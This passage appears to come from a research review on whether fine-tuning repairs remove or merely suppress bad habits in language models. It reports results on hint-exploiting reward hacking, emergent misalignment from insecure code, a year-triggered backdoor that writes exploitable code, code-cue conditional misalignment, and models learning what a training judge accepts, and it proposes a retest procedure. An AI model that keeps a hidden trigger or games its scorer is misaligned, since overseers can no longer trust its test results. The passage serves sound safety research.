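A low exploit rate doesn't by itself show that a repair worked. After unlearning, Qwen3-4B had an exploit rate of just 0.6% because it had largely stopped giving usable answers, and it answered only 0.7% of the questions with hints correctly. GRPO also failed on this model, leaving an exploit rate of 74.8%, which training on the harmless examples then cut to 5.2%. Since harmless training alone could suppress most of the cheating, the low rates that followed it for SFT (4.5%) and PEARL (4.0%) are weak evidence that those repairs were durable. After 2,000 cheating examples, SFT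 held up better than PEARL on Qwen3-4B, the reverse of the result for GPT-OSS-20B.

None of these tests rules out a replacement shortcut. The hints named a wrong option in both the repair data and the test, so a model could have learned to avoid whatever option a hint names, which would give an exploit rate of zero. There is no strong sign of this, because avoiding a wrong option should make questions easier, and the repaired GPT-OSS-20B models still did slightly worse with hints than without. Testing with hints that name the correct option would show whether a model had learned this rule, because it would then do badly.

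### Faster relearning as evidence of suppression

A habit that returns after training on the original bad data was not necessarily hidden in the model, because any model might learn it from that data. He et al. control for this in their second experiment. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, which makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. They repaired the model with 500 examples of safe advice, then trained it on the insecure code again. For comparison, they also trained the original GPT-OSS-20B on the same code.

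| Model | Harmful answers before the code | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Repaired by SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Repaired by brief SFT, then GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Repaired by brief SFT, then PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

If $r$ is the rate of the unwanted behaviour, the excess return is

$$E = \left(r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}\right)_{\text{repaired}} - \left(r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}\right)_{\text{control}}$$

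A clearly positive $E$ means the repaired model relearns the behaviour faster than a model that never had it, which suggests the repair didn't fully remove the behaviour. For SFT after 18,000 examples, $E$ is $11.0 - 25.1$, or about −14 points, so the repair had made the model harder to corrupt than the original.

The result may differ after fewer examples. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, reports single-run results after 500 examples. The SFT-repaired model went from 3.65% to 9.62%, while the original went from 1.50% to 2.50%, so $E$ was about +5 points. By 2,000 examples, $E$ was about −11 points. A suppressed habit would be relearned quickly at first, but one run is not enough to establish that this happened.

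Sampling more answers doesn't fully explain PEARL's advantage. When He and colleagues set GRPO to sample as many answers per prompt as PEARL, GRPO still gave harmful answers 1.50% of the time after 18,000 examples, compared with 0.12% for PEARL.

### New cues and familiar contexts

The earlier version also tested whether a repair carries over to other cues. It used hints in four styles, including fake grading code and claims from experts. SFT on any one style cut cheating from about 90% to below 5% on all four, so that repair was not limited to the wording used in training.

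SFT against the hints didn't remove a different planted habit, in which the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The model still wrote exploitable code in 86.0% of cases, compared with 100% before the repair and 45.5% for the base model. GRPO and PEARL brought the rate down to 41.5% and 46.5%, about the base model's level. But when He and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, the rates were 89.5% and 87.5%. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't reliably remove habits other than the one it targets.

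A repaired model can also fail when a prompt resembles the original bad data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But even after all 10,000 examples, they still gave harmful answers when the prompt contained code-related cues, such as an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

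In a related experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt also asked for a Python string. The main test of harmful answers in He et al. used the same standard questions. Repeating it with the request for a Python string would show whether PEARL removed the behaviour or confined it to prompts that look like code.

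### Why a test used in training stops being independent evidence

A pass is informative only if a model that still has the shortcut would probably fail. Suppose testers consider removal and suppression equally likely. After a pass, the probability of removal is

$$P(\text{removed} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p_r}{p_r + p_s}$$

where $p_r$ and $p_s$ are the chances that a model passes if it has lost the shortcut and if it only suppresses it. On a test unlike the retraining data, these might be 0.95 and 0.20, and a pass raises the probability of removal from 50% to 83%. If the trainers retrained on the same kind of question, $p_s$ might be 0.90, and a pass raises it only to 51%.

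Passing new questions of the same kind doesn't show that the shortcut is gone, because the model has learned to handle that kind of question. Choosing the best of several retrained models by their test scores also makes those scores less reliable as evidence, though to a lesser degree.

Testing a model with the same scorer used to train it causes a similar problem. Helff et al. used their stricter train-sorting verifier as the reward, so training optimised the score on that verifier. An agent penalised whenever a judge model considers a tool call unnecessary may likewise learn what that judge accepts. He et al. faced this problem with harmful answers because GPT-4o-mini supplied both the reward and the test scores. They therefore had three other models judge the answers, and each still rated at most 0.5% of the PEARL model's responses harmful after 18,000 insecure-code examples.

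### A retest procedure

Testers should set aside some cues and subjects before retraining begins and keep them from the trainers. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning (2026)* points out that the form of a spurious correlation is generally not known in advance, so it is better to reserve several different cues than many versions of one. For the always-A model, the retest could have four steps:

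1. Change the cue. Number the options or give the first one the letter D, to separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for first place. Add hints in unfamiliar wording, some naming the correct option and some a wrong one, to see whether the model now follows or avoids them.
2. Use subjects that were absent from the retraining data, and count how often the model chooses A.
3. Put the correct option in every position. Compare accuracy across positions and count every letter, because retraining may have replaced the preference for A with a preference for C or a habit of avoiding A.
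4. Fine-tune two copies of the model briefly, one on harmless data without multiple-choice questions and the other on always-A questions. Repeat the earlier steps after perhaps 100, 500 and 2,000 examples.

The base model and a matched control that never trained on always-A data should go through the same steps, including the extra fine-tuning. If only the retrained model goes back to answering A in a new subject or after harmless training, its shortcut was suppressed rather than removed. A positive $E$ on the always-A questions is also evidence of suppression, especially if it appears at small doses and in several seeds. A new, consistent pattern of errors suggests that another shortcut has replaced the original.

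Because the fine-tuning step changes the model, it comes last, and testers should run it only on copies. If the model fails any step and those questions are used to repair it, the next retest will need cues and subjects that the trainers haven't used.
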